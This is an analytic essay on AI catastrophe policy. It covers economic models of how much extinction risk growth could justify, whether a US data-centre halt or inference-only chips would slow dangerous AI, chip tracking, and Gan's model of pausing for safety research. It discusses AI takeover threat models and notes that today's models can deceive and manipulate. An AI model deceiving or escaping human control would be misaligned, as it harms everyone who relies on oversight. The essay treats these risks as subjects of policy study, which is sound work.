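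These worries have much less force at 1 per cent, which is close to an American's lifetime chance of dying on the roads, a risk people wear seatbelts to reduce without being considered fanatical. If Hubinger's estimate is anywhere near right, the probability of the catastrophe isn't tiny, but how much a halt would reduce it is uncertain.

### How much risk would 30 per cent growth justify?

The calculations so far estimate what safety is worth. In their April 2026 paper, Jakub Growiec of the SGH Warsaw School of Economics and Klaus Prettner of the Vienna University of Economics and Business instead ask how much danger people should accept in return for great wealth.

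Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, imagine a benevolent planner deciding for humanity whether to accept transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If the planner refuses, the economy grows by 1.75 per cent a year and AI poses no danger. If the planner accepts, AI takes over the running of the world. With probability p it has the wrong goals and everyone dies at once, and otherwise the economy grows by 30 per cent a year for ever. They assume that growth this fast needs an AI takeover, because human decisions would slow it down.

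The planner adds up well-being over all future years, discounting each year by 3 per cent. Call the total W₀ without the AI and W₁ with an AI that turns out well. Extinction counts as zero, so the gamble is worth taking if

(1 − p) × W₁ > W₀,

and the highest acceptable risk is 1 − W₀/W₁.

The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. At 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $50,000 to $100,000 is as good as going from $100,000 to $200,000. At 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. These are the limits at the 3 per cent discount rate:

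| Risk aversion | Growth of 5% a year | Growth of 30% a year | Growth of 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 40% | Anything short of certain extinction | Anything short of certain extinction |
| 1 | 9% | 45% | 53% |
| 1.5 | 0.11% | 0.28% | 0.30% |
| 2 | 0.0005% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

(One sentence in the paper gives the limit for 1.5 as 0.0028 per cent. That is a misprint, as its table has 0.0028, which is 0.28 per cent.)

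A planner with a risk aversion of 1 would accept an almost 50 per cent chance of extinction in exchange for 30 per cent growth, while one with a risk aversion of 2 would refuse even a one-in-50,000 chance. Studies of people's behaviour mostly find values above 1, and Growiec and Prettner treat 1.5 as realistic.

### Why the acceptable risk collapses

The reason is that above 1, well-being has a ceiling. If consumption c is measured in multiples of the minimum a person needs to survive, well-being at a risk aversion of 2 is

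1 − 1/c.

Someone with ten times the minimum has a well-being of 0.9, someone with a hundred times has 0.99, and someone with a thousand times has 0.999. Well-being cannot exceed 1, however rich a person becomes. At a risk aversion of 1, well-being is the logarithm of c, which has no upper limit, so enough growth can make up for almost any gamble.

A person who already has 0.99 can gain at most another 0.01 from AI but can lose the whole 0.99. That person would be foolish to accept more than about a 1 per cent chance of death, even for infinite wealth. Faster growth makes little difference in the lower half of the table for the same reason. At a risk aversion of 1.5, unlimited wealth from the first day would raise the limit only from 0.28 to about 0.36 per cent.

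The argument comes from an earlier paper by Jones, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) supposed that running an advanced AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent risk of extinction for each year of use. People decide how long to leave it on. At a risk aversion of 1, they should run it for 40 years, which makes them 55 times richer and carries a total risk of

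1 − e^(−0.01 × 40) ≈ 33%.

At a risk aversion of 2, they should switch it off after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a total risk of 4 per cent. At 3, the total risk falls to 2 per cent. If each year of use carries a 2 per cent risk instead of 1 per cent, they should never switch it on, even at a risk aversion of 1. Jones found one major exception, AI that helps people live longer, because extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra money does.

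When risk aversion rises from 1 to 2, the acceptable risk falls from 33 to 4 per cent in Jones's calculation and from 45 to 0.001 per cent in Growiec and Prettner's. Much of the difference comes from how rich Growiec and Prettner assume people already are. Their results fit a starting consumption of about 47,000 times the survival minimum. A person in a rich country spends close to 47,000 dollars a year, so this amounts to assuming that a person can survive on one dollar a year. At a risk aversion of 2, people would then already have 99.998 per cent of the highest possible well-being, so AI could add almost nothing.

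Growiec and Prettner's starting point also implies a very high value of life. With a risk aversion of 2, it makes a year of life worth about 47,000 times annual consumption. Jones uses six times annual consumption, in line with the $10 million that agencies use as the value of a whole life.

A survival minimum of $1,000 a year is more plausible. If everything else in their calculation stays the same, the acceptable risk for 30 per cent growth becomes:

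| Risk aversion | Survival minimum of about $1 a year | Survival minimum of $1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 68% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 9% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1.2% |

The limit still falls steeply as risk aversion rises, so the ceiling on well-being matters. But the very small figures depend on the assumption about survival, so anyone who quotes 0.28 per cent as the largest risk society should accept is relying on that assumption.

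In the version of the model where extinction happens either immediately or never, a planner who cares more about the distant future accepts a higher risk. At a risk aversion of 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 per cent raises the acceptable risk from 45 to 69 per cent, because the planner puts more value on the centuries of wealth that follow if people survive. The effect reverses when the danger comes later. If extinction were certain to follow eventually, a planner with a risk aversion of 1.5 would accept the AI only if it left people at least 196 years. Lowering the discount rate to 1 per cent raises that minimum to about 613 years.

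### Paying to remove the danger

Growiec and Prettner also ask how much consumption people would give up to make AI safer if it were coming anyway. Even a planner with a risk aversion of 1, who tolerates far more danger than one at 1.5 or 2, would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. That is less extreme than it sounds, because an economy growing by 30 per cent a year would make up the loss in seven or eight years, though people would be much poorer until then.

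Actual spending is far below this. Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that around $50 million was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, and about 400 people worldwide worked on alignment in 2022. Both figures have surely risen since. They conclude that the world invests far too little in safety, and the gap is so wide that this conclusion probably holds despite the problem with the survival minimum. It also assumes that more money would buy more safety. The planner in their model pays for a guarantee, but no such guarantee is available in practice.

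Growiec and Prettner overstate their result when they say that the planner would pay at least 10 per cent of consumption even on Yann LeCun's very low estimate. Their calculation assumes that AI has taken over, and uses a 1 per cent chance that it has the wrong goals from the start and another 1 per cent chance that it goes wrong 50 years later, for a total risk of about 2 per cent. LeCun puts the risk below 0.01 per cent, largely because he doesn't expect a takeover.

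Hubinger's estimate of the risk, more than 10 per cent, is within the acceptable limit for a planner with a risk aversion of 1, but too high for one with a risk aversion of 1.5 or 2, whichever survival minimum is used. Two people can therefore agree with him about the danger and still disagree about whether to build the technology, because one of them cares much more about becoming very rich.

Growiec and Prettner expect that in practice a few political leaders and heads of AI companies will make the choice, rather than a benevolent planner. Their careers suggest that these people are unusually willing to take risks, and they may also feel that competitors leave them no alternative. If one of them has a risk aversion of 1 and most of the public is nearer 1.5, that person could accept a 40 per cent chance of extinction on behalf of billions of people who would refuse a 10 per cent chance.

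## Would stopping construction slow dangerous AI? The proposal to control chips instead

A construction halt could reduce the risk of extinction mainly by slowing the development of dangerous AI. This depends on several steps, each of which can fail. Fewer new data centres should mean fewer AI chips in use. Developers would then have less computing power for research and training, so more capable models would arrive later.

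### How fast computing power is growing

The best public figures come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after a surge in 2023. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* estimates that the world's total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* gives a more recent figure of 2.6-fold over a single year.

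The compute used to train leading AI models has grown faster than the total supply. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has increased about fivefold a year since 2020. Developers can increase training compute faster than the supply grows by running their biggest jobs for longer or giving them a larger share of the chips, so slower growth in hardware would not immediately mean smaller training runs.

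Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put the American share of the computing power installed since 2022 at 72 per cent and China's at about 10 per cent. A US-wide halt would therefore cover most of the growth, whereas a developer facing a ban in one Ohio town can build in the next county.

### Chips that keep working

A halt would leave existing data centres running, and they are already large enough to train models beyond today's best. The largest training run with a public estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, used about 9.4 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Our World in Data. That is 94 times the threshold in the superintelligence bill from Sanders and Casar. Many of the newest models have no public estimate.

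The New Carlisle data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, has as much computing power as roughly 700,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, by Epoch AI's estimate. Suppose an H100 performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and a training run achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. This one site could then repeat the GPT-6 Astra run in

9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (700,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 3.4 million seconds,

or 39 days. In six months it could complete a run nearly five times as large, which is about as much growth as the trend brings in a year. Training runs could therefore stay on trend for the first year of a halt without any new hardware at all.

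Larger data centres make it easier to train more capable models, according to Epoch AI, and the record for the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A halt would stop that growth in the United States, but companies could still spread a training run over several sites, with some loss of efficiency.

Companies could also put newer chips into existing buildings. If a new chip does twice as many calculations for the same electricity, replacing every chip doubles a site's computing power without new construction. A halt that covered only new buildings would not prevent this, though the federal bill's ban on "upgrading" might.

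### Chips that go elsewhere

Suppose the world's AI computing power stands at 100 units and would normally reach 260 after a year, in line with Li's figure. About 72 per cent of the 160 new units, or 115, would go to the United States. If a halt kept all 115 out of use, the world would reach 145 units. If companies installed half of the 115 abroad, it would reach about 200. If they installed all of them abroad, it would still reach 260, and the halt would have changed only where the chips were located.

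Moving all the construction abroad would take time, since foreign sites also need land, power and permits. The bill's export clause would forbid most of that move for data centres using American chips. Without such a clause, the effect of a halt would depend on how slowly foreign governments issued permits and power companies supplied electricity.

### From customers to research

A developer short of chips could move some from serving customers to research. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, includes an example of how a company might report its use of compute, with 64 per cent going to research to make AI more capable and 19 per cent to serving customers. These figures are illustrative, not measurements of a real company.

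If that company cut off every customer, its research compute would rise by 30 per cent (19 ÷ 64). At 2.6-fold growth a year, new hardware normally adds that much in a little over three months. So the switch would make up for only a short halt, and the company would lose its revenue from customers.

A halt could also lead some companies to move chips from research to customers, which would slow dangerous AI more than the halt alone. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, finds that demand for tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, is growing much faster than the supply of computing power. A halt would widen that gap and push prices up, which might make it more profitable to use the chips for customers. A company that expects to win the race to superintelligence would probably not take chips away from research.

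### A year with no new hardware

Even with a fixed stock of chips, AI would keep improving, because researchers find ways to get more from the same hardware. Epoch AI reports that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. Some of that fall comes from cheaper chips and competition, and it doesn't directly measure progress in training.

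A simple example shows how much a pause in hardware might matter. Multiply growth in hardware by growth in the efficiency of algorithms to get growth in "effective compute". Suppose that hardware would normally grow 2.6-fold in a year and that better algorithms make each calculation three times as useful. Effective compute then normally grows by

2.6 × 3 = 7.8 times.

If hardware stops for the year and algorithms carry on as before, it grows threefold. On the normal trend, threefold growth takes

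12 × ln 3 ÷ ln 7.8 ≈ 6.4 months,

so a year-long freeze would delay AI by 5.6 months. Other assumptions give different delays:

| Invented case | Hardware growth during the halt | Algorithmic growth during the halt | Delay after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new hardware, algorithms unaffected | None | 3 times | 5.6 months |
| Some new chips go into existing buildings | 1.5 times | 3 times | 3.2 months |
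| No new hardware, and fewer experiments slow the algorithms | None | 2 times | 8.0 months |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year, halt or no halt | None | 10 times | 3.5 months |

How much a construction freeze would slow AI depends most on how much progress in algorithms relies on chips. Researchers test a new training method by running it, often many times, so a chip shortage slows this progress too. AI agents that do research also need chips to run on. If these effects are strong, a freeze could delay AI by more than the loss of hardware alone would. But some improvements need little computing power, and a chip shortage would give researchers a stronger reason to look for them.

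The delay lasts only if hardware growth resumes at its old rate after the halt. If companies stockpile chips during the halt and install them all when it ends, they could recover most of the lost time within months. Each extra year of the halt would add further delay. Starting early would also matter, because a halt does not affect chips already in place, and at 2.6-fold annual growth the stock of chips is almost seven times as large after two years.

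No published forecast seems to isolate what an American construction halt would do to AI timelines. The closest is Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a different policy. If AI companies limited research on capabilities to 15 per cent of their compute from January 2027, they write, it would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. For the company in their example, that would mean cutting research compute to less than a quarter of its present level. A complete freeze on hardware would take about a year and a half to leave research that far below its normal trend:

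ln(64 ÷ 15) ÷ ln 2.6 ≈ 1.5 years.

Larsen and Dean think one year is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use that year to agree on something more durable, and they aren't very confident in any detail of their plan. Their policy also requires companies to log every job on their chips, separate capabilities research from other work, and let an outside auditor check the result. A construction halt is far easier to verify because anyone can see whether building continues.

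### The hardwired pause

David Krueger's alternative to a moratorium on data centres is to change the chips. In November 2026 he and a team of 26 researchers published a paper proposing a "hardwired" pause. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train AI and would instead make "inference-only" chips, which can only run approved models.

Today's AI chips can both train models and run them because training and inference use much the same arithmetic. To answer a question, a chip multiplies the user's input by the model's weights, the internal numbers set during training. Training starts the same way, but the chip then compares the output with a target, works backwards to find how each weight contributed to the error, and changes the weights slightly. It repeats this an enormous number of times while exchanging results with thousands of other chips. A chip that could not work backwards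 or store new weights would be of little use for training.

Krueger's main argument is that inference-only chips would stay harmless in the wrong hands. Export controls and audits fail when somebody steals, seizes or smuggles the hardware, but a stolen inference-only chip could run only models the authorities had already approved. A government that wanted to continue in secret would have to hide many old chips or build new ones itself, and Krueger thinks both would be very difficult.

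The plan would restrict what people can do with new chips but, unlike a construction halt, would allow new data centres. Electricians could keep building them, and the owners could sell as much of today's AI as people wanted to buy.

### Can anyone make a chip that runs AI but can't train it?

Several companies already sell chips designed mainly for inference, but these chips may still be able to train models. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that someone has described training a model on Inferentia, an Amazon chip made for inference. To prevent this, future chips would have to be deliberately bad at training. The paper rates the idea as moderately feasible within one to four years and suggests that some existing designs may qualify because they perform operations in an inflexible order. It also warns that people would try hard to get around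 the limits.

Restricting a chip to approved models is a further problem. One method is a lock that makes the chip check for a digital signature before it runs anything. That lets the authorities approve new models later, but somebody could steal the signing key or tamper with the lock. Another method is to build the model into the chip permanently. Taalas, a start-up with 25 employees, already does something like this commercially and spent only $30 million on research and development before its launch, according to The Next Platform (2026). A model in fixed circuits is much harder to replace with a dangerous one, but it is also much harder to repair. If researchers found that an approved model helped people make weapons, the chips' owners might have to scrap them.

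More fundamentally, running models is part of developing them. Larsen and Dean count some inference as capabilities research, including coding agents' work and the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, which developers score and train on. An approved model on an inference-only chip could still write better training software or generate data for its successor. Krueger's claim that these chips "cannot be used to advance the frontier" is therefore too strong, although developers would still need other chips to train a more capable model.

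A ban would also be hard to time. If governments banned training chips before manufacturers had a working replacement, the supply of new AI chips would stop until one was ready, but waiting for the replacement could let companies keep buying ordinary chips for up to four years.

### Finding the chips already sold

Krueger says governments could locate and govern more than 99.9 per cent of existing AI chips. The general idea is plausible. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, points out that an H100 costs around $30,000 and needs the power and cooling of a data centre, so few people have one at home. According to Epoch AI, five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, so inspectors could start with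 those companies' records.

The last few chips would be much harder to find. If those five companies declared everything, the other 29 per cent would contain all the missing chips, and to reach 99.9 per cent overall inspectors could miss only

0.1 ÷ 29 ≈ 0.3 per cent

of them, or about one in 290. Some of those chips belong to smaller firms, universities and foreign governments, and smugglers have moved others under false papers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that selling chips to many small owners makes it significantly harder to gather them up later. It recommends limiting direct sales to small buyers and renting them computing power over the internet instead.

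New chips could report their location. The Chip Security Act, which Congress is considering as part of its annual defence bill, would require some way to verify where advanced chips are, such as inspections, statements from companies or signals from the chips themselves. In March, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and a cosponsor of the act, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Verifying a chip's location also would not show whether it was being used to train a banned model.

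How much damage could the remaining 0.1 per cent do? Suppose the world has the equivalent of 30 million H100s, a round figure for illustration. The missing chips would amount to 30,000. If someone gathered them in one place, at the same 40 per cent efficiency as before, a run as large as GPT-6 Astra's would take

9.4 × 10²⁶ ÷ (30,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 78 million seconds,

or two and a half years. A secret project that slow would be unlikely to overtake today's leading companies.

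Better algorithms would gradually make the hidden chips more dangerous. If training became three times as efficient every year, the same result would need 243 times less computation after five years, and 1,000 hidden chips could achieve it in under four months. Progress would probably be slower once most researchers had lost their training hardware, but a hardwired pause would still eventually fail unless it became stricter over time.

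Stricter rules might one day extend to personal computers. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten was already "especially scared" of a suggestion that phone and laptop makers might modify their chips to prevent AI training, because it would give someone else control over what people do on their own machines. But Krueger's proposal covers specialised AI chips, which hardly anyone owns personally. The objection would be much more serious if ordinary computers could train dangerous models.

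### China

Krueger says his plan would work "without trusting China". That is a reasonable claim about a scenario in which China signs an agreement and then cheats. Making advanced AI chips requires a long chain of specialised suppliers, and according to the Yudkowsky and Soares website, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to copy it. Doing so in secret would be harder still, because the factories are huge and depend on equipment that very few companies can make.

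The claim is weaker if China refuses to take part. China already makes its own AI chips, though they are less advanced than Nvidia's, and it wouldn't need to hide the factories. American rules could keep training chips made with American technology out of China, and the United States would start with about seven times as much computing power. But that lead would not last if American companies stopped training and Chinese ones carried on. Krueger calls for an international moratorium, so the two governments would still need a deal, though his plan reduces how much they would have to trust each other afterwards.

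Other proposals start with an international agreement. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large training runs and dangerous research while people kept using current, safe AI. Verification is a key part of their plan because the parties don't trust each other. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also argues that a slowdown by one country alone doesn't work, and wrote the piece partly for people who want slower AI for ordinary reasons such as their jobs. Inference-only chips could help verify such an agreement, since an inspector who finds only those chips in a building has good evidence that nobody is training AI there.

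### What it would cost

Krueger argues that a hardwired pause could cost the economy less than a construction halt. Companies would keep building data centres and selling AI, and Sevilla's finding that demand is outpacing supply suggests that the new chips would sell.

Replacing the old chips early would be expensive. New Carlisle has cost about $35 billion, and if two-thirds of that went on chips, replacing them all would cost about $23 billion at that site alone. Governments could save most of that money by closely supervising the old chips until they wore out, but would then depend on that supervision for years.

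Investors might also lose interest, because much of the money going into AI is a bet on better models. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period without funding, because investment depends on momentum that would be hard to restart. This is a serious objection to a short pause, but it is closer to an advantage for someone who, like Krueger, wants AI development to stop indefinitely. A sudden collapse in investment would still hurt people who have nothing to do with AI.

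The public might support a plan like this. josefely cites an October poll which found that 64 per cent of American adults think AI is developing too fast. But Krueger would have to win the support of residents who fought a data centre over its noise, and using different chips would not address that complaint.

### Which harms each policy would reach

Nobody has tried either policy on a national scale, so this comparison is an inference from how each would work.

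| Harm | Construction halt | Inference-only chips |
|---|---|---|
| Developers train a much more capable model | Delays it, perhaps by months for each year of the halt | Prevents it, if governments control the old chips and other countries take part |
| Today's AI replaces office workers | Slows it if AI becomes expensive enough | Allows it, and may speed it up by making AI cheaper to run |
| Future AI replaces workers whom today's models can't | Delays it slightly | Prevents most of it |
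| Construction workers lose their jobs | Causes it | Mostly avoids it |
| Data centres raise bills and use water | Stops new sites from adding to it | Does nothing |

A construction halt might slow job losses because it mainly limits how much AI people can run, but efficiency gains would weaken this effect. In the earlier example, the price of AI had to rise tenfold to save a clerk's job. If the cost of running that AI fell ninefold in a year, the slow end of Epoch AI's range, it would cancel almost all of that rise. The cost would probably fall less during a halt because fewer new chips would be available, but the halt would protect the clerk's job for a few years at most.

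Inference-only chips would hold AI at roughly its present level of ability while more employers adopted it. Most American workplaces don't use AI yet, so today's models could keep displacing people for many years after training stopped. Cheaper, specialised chips might make the job losses happen sooner. A clerk would be worse off than under a construction halt, while a surgeon or an electrician whose job needs abilities that AI still lacks would be safer.

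Neither policy would do much about a dangerous model that somebody had already trained. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) points out that governments would then have to concentrate on inference, because limits on training would come too late. Krueger's plan would depend on the list of approved models. If officials had approved the dangerous model before anyone understood what it could do, the new chips would still run it.

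## What a pause could achieve: Gan's model of safety research and delay

The value of a pause in AI development depends on what researchers learn during it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says this is why the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense to him. The models of that time could not deceive or manipulate anyone to a significant degree, so he compares studying their dangers to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and manipulate, so researchers can now study these dangers directly. He now believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

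### Proposals to slow down

In August 2026, shortly after employees of the leading developers called for "deliberately pacing" AI, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the American government:

1. Companies temporarily stop improving their most advanced models and could, for example, have to use all their compute to serve customers.
2. Companies use at least 70 per cent of their compute for customers and 25 per cent for safety research. They publish the safety research, so a company that secretly used it to improve its models would be helping its competitors too.
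3. Companies do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Independent assessors estimate how dangerous each company's work is, and no company may incur more than 1 per cent existential risk a month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option in principle but the hardest to run well. Companies would press the assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. The cap is also very loose by ordinary standards. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The group's earlier plan for an international agreement was more ambitious and would have delayed superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

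Amodei's milder plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company, then adds coordination among companies in democratic countries and finally between governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but he asked for a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic adopted 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

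In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is nearly speechless at the 14-day wait. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the extra year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Even these totals probably overstate the delay, because a company could continue research with its older models while it waited.

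### Three uses for compute, two sources of danger

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a government could promise to limit both danger and delay. His model begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI dominates the best human experts at virtually every intellectual task.

During that period, a developer divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. At full speed, their shares are 45, 50 and 5 per cent respectively. Total compute doubles every six months. Capability research speeds up as models improve, because the models help with it. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge that makes the current model and every later one less dangerous.

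The danger has two sources. State hazard comes from having a model of a given ability in use, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard comes from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Its total depends on how far the developer advances, however long that takes. In any month,

hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed of advance) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. A developer that slows down without learning anything incurs the same total step hazard and more state hazard, because it spends longer at each level.

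Adding up the hazard over the whole period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives an H of 0.12 and a probability of about 11 per cent. To convert a probability of 75 per cent into H, work backwards:

1 − e^(−H) = 0.75
e^(−H) = 0.25
H = ln 4 ≈ 1.39.

H can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. Halving it to 0.69 would lower the probability from 75 to 50 per cent. Lowering the probability to 8 per cent would require H to fall to about 0.08, a seventeenth of its starting value.

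The same formula shows a problem with the 1 per cent cap, which allows more total risk the longer development takes. In the AI Futures Project's worked example, regulation lowers the probability of an AI takeover from 75 to about 40 per cent. Three companies that each ran at the cap for 18 months would have an H of 0.54, or a takeover probability of 42 per cent, which is close to the group's figure. But the group expects development to take 18 months at full speed. If regulation added a year, the same three companies could reach an H of 0.9, or 59 per cent. To stay at 40 per cent over 30 months, they would have to average just under 0.6 per cent a month each.

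### Learning first and developing later

Gan's scenario starts from a worked example in which AI development runs at full speed for 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people permanently lose control of AI. Three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, when the models are strongest and improving fastest.

He then sets two limits. The combined hazard from all three companies may not exceed 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 per cent for each company. No level of ability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed, in case a rival reaches it first.

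By the end of development, the state hazard without any safety knowledge would be about 57 times the limit. Bringing it down that far takes 5.8 halvings. At the productivity that Gan assumes, and with all compute devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 for development and 12 of delay. If safety research turned out to be less than

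17.2 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.57

times as productive as he assumes, no policy could keep within both limits. Pausing earlier, later or more often would not help, because there wouldn't be enough time to learn what the last model requires.

Gan's preferred policy has two stages. For the first 12 months, the developer pauses development and puts all its compute into safety research. Because its compute quadruples in that time, it can then follow the original development schedule, a year late, with 12.5 per cent of its compute instead of 50. The other 87.5 per cent stays in safety research until development ends in month 30. This policy respects both limits as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any policy would work.

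With safety research at a productivity of 0.69, the policy leaves an 8 per cent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. This comparison slightly understates the policy's benefit, because the 75 per cent figure assumes fully productive safety research. Under that assumption, the policy's risk would be 2 per cent.

In Gan's model, a pause would lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, and customers would get nothing for 30 months. The five-year loss is small only because compute keeps growing, so most of the value comes near the end. Gan doesn't model how a company would pay its bills during the 30 months without customers, and the 13 per cent doesn't include people who might die waiting for better treatments.

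A gentler version begins with 7.5 months of learning, then gives 21 per cent of compute to capability research, 40 per cent to safety research and 39 per cent to customers. It reduces services over five years by 4.1 per cent and leaves an 8 per cent risk, but it guarantees that both limits are met only if safety research is at least as productive as assumed.

Gan reports services and risk separately. If a catastrophe ended the services too, customers would have a strong reason to prefer the slow policy. At full speed they could expect to receive a little over a quarter of the five-year total, since there would be only a 25 per cent chance of reaching the later years. Under the policy they could expect

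0.92 × 87% ≈ 80%.

### Judgements, not measurements

The figures of 18 months, 75 per cent, 40 per cent and a year's delay are all the AI Futures Project's judgements. The group gives the two probabilities only as an example and says it is highly uncertain how hard alignment is.

Nobody has measured how much danger safety research averts, so Gan derives a figure by working backwards from the fall in probability from 75 to 40 per cent. He treats the regulation in the example as a 12-month pause at the start, with compute held constant and 5 per cent of it used for safety research. Each month of research then has to remove 8.3 per cent of all later hazard. After 12 months about 36 per cent of the hazard is left, so H falls from 1.39 to 0.49. The pause itself adds 0.02, giving a total of 0.51, which corresponds to a probability of 40 per cent.

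One of the model's inputs is a judgement that a pause would work, so the model isn't evidence that it would. It is more useful for showing how wrong that judgement could be before the plan fails. The policy would still succeed if safety research were 30 per cent less productive than assumed, but at half the assumed productivity no policy would.

Someone with a lower p(doom) can use the same model. If the risk at full speed were 10 per cent instead of 75, every hazard would shrink in proportion, and the two-stage policy would leave a risk of about 0.6 per cent. The policy would still reduce five-year services by 13 per cent and cut customers off for 30 months, so the trade-off would be less attractive. It would also be worse if development took 36 months even at full speed, because the policy would then reduce five-year services by 43 per cent and customers would wait four years.

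The most doubtful assumption is that what researchers learn from early models will protect people from much stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless by the end, safety research would have to be 1.07 times as productive as assumed. This is a mild version of Amodei's point about bacteria, and a reason to pause later, when the models are more like those stronger ones. Gan tests a case in which half the knowledge is lost and stronger models make safety research three times as productive. In that case, a year-long pause works best if it starts in month nine, which cuts the risk by 48 percentage points. Pausing at the start cuts it by 45 points, so starting too early would do fairly little harm.

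### When a pause adds danger

Suppose safety researchers learn nothing during a pause and the developer gets no new chips. Afterwards, it goes through the same levels of ability at the same speed, with the same knowledge as before. The pause has only added exposure to the current model:

increase in H = length of the pause × the current model's state hazard.

In Gan's scenario, the first model has a state hazard of 0.00235 a month, so a year's pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard. Just before the end, the state hazard is about 0.6 a month, so waiting another month then would carry a 45 per cent chance of catastrophe.

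If compute grows during the pause, the pause can raise or lower the risk. The developer resumes with more chips and passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which reduces the state hazard there. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard while the developer waits and removes 0.201 afterwards, so the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent even though nobody has learnt anything. Waiting adds more risk when the current model is more dangerous, and a 12-month pause that starts in about month 13 or later increases the overall risk.

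A benefit that comes from rushing through the most dangerous stage is hard to trust. Gan acknowledges that it depends on step hazard being proportional to speed. If a hurried developer tests each new model less carefully, every step becomes more dangerous, and the sprint after a pause could do more harm than the pause did good. The AI Futures Project similarly worries that international agreements could leave a large stock of unused compute and lead to very rapid development if they collapsed.

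How a government slows development matters as much as whether it does. The table shows the percentage-point change in the probability of catastrophe when each rule delays AI by a year. The starting risk is 75 per cent in both columns.

| Rule | Safety research as productive as assumed | Safety research a quarter as productive |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of compute for customers and safety | −58.6 | −15.3 |
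| Pause, with research chips moved to safety | −54.8 | −20.8 |
| Pause, with all chips serving customers | −12.3 | −6.4 |
| Monthly cap on danger | −10.5 | +24.5 |
| AI research only with older models | −6.8 | +12.1 |

Most of the benefit of a pause comes from moving chips into safety research. If the chips serve customers instead, as in the simplest form of the AI Futures Project's first option, the risk falls by only 12 points.

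The group's preferred option, the monthly cap, does surprisingly badly, partly because Gan simulates one crude way of complying, in which companies go at full speed until they reach the cap and then slow down just enough to stay under it. Most of the delay therefore comes late, when each extra month is dangerous and there is little development left that new knowledge could make safer. His two-stage policy respects the same cap and does far better.

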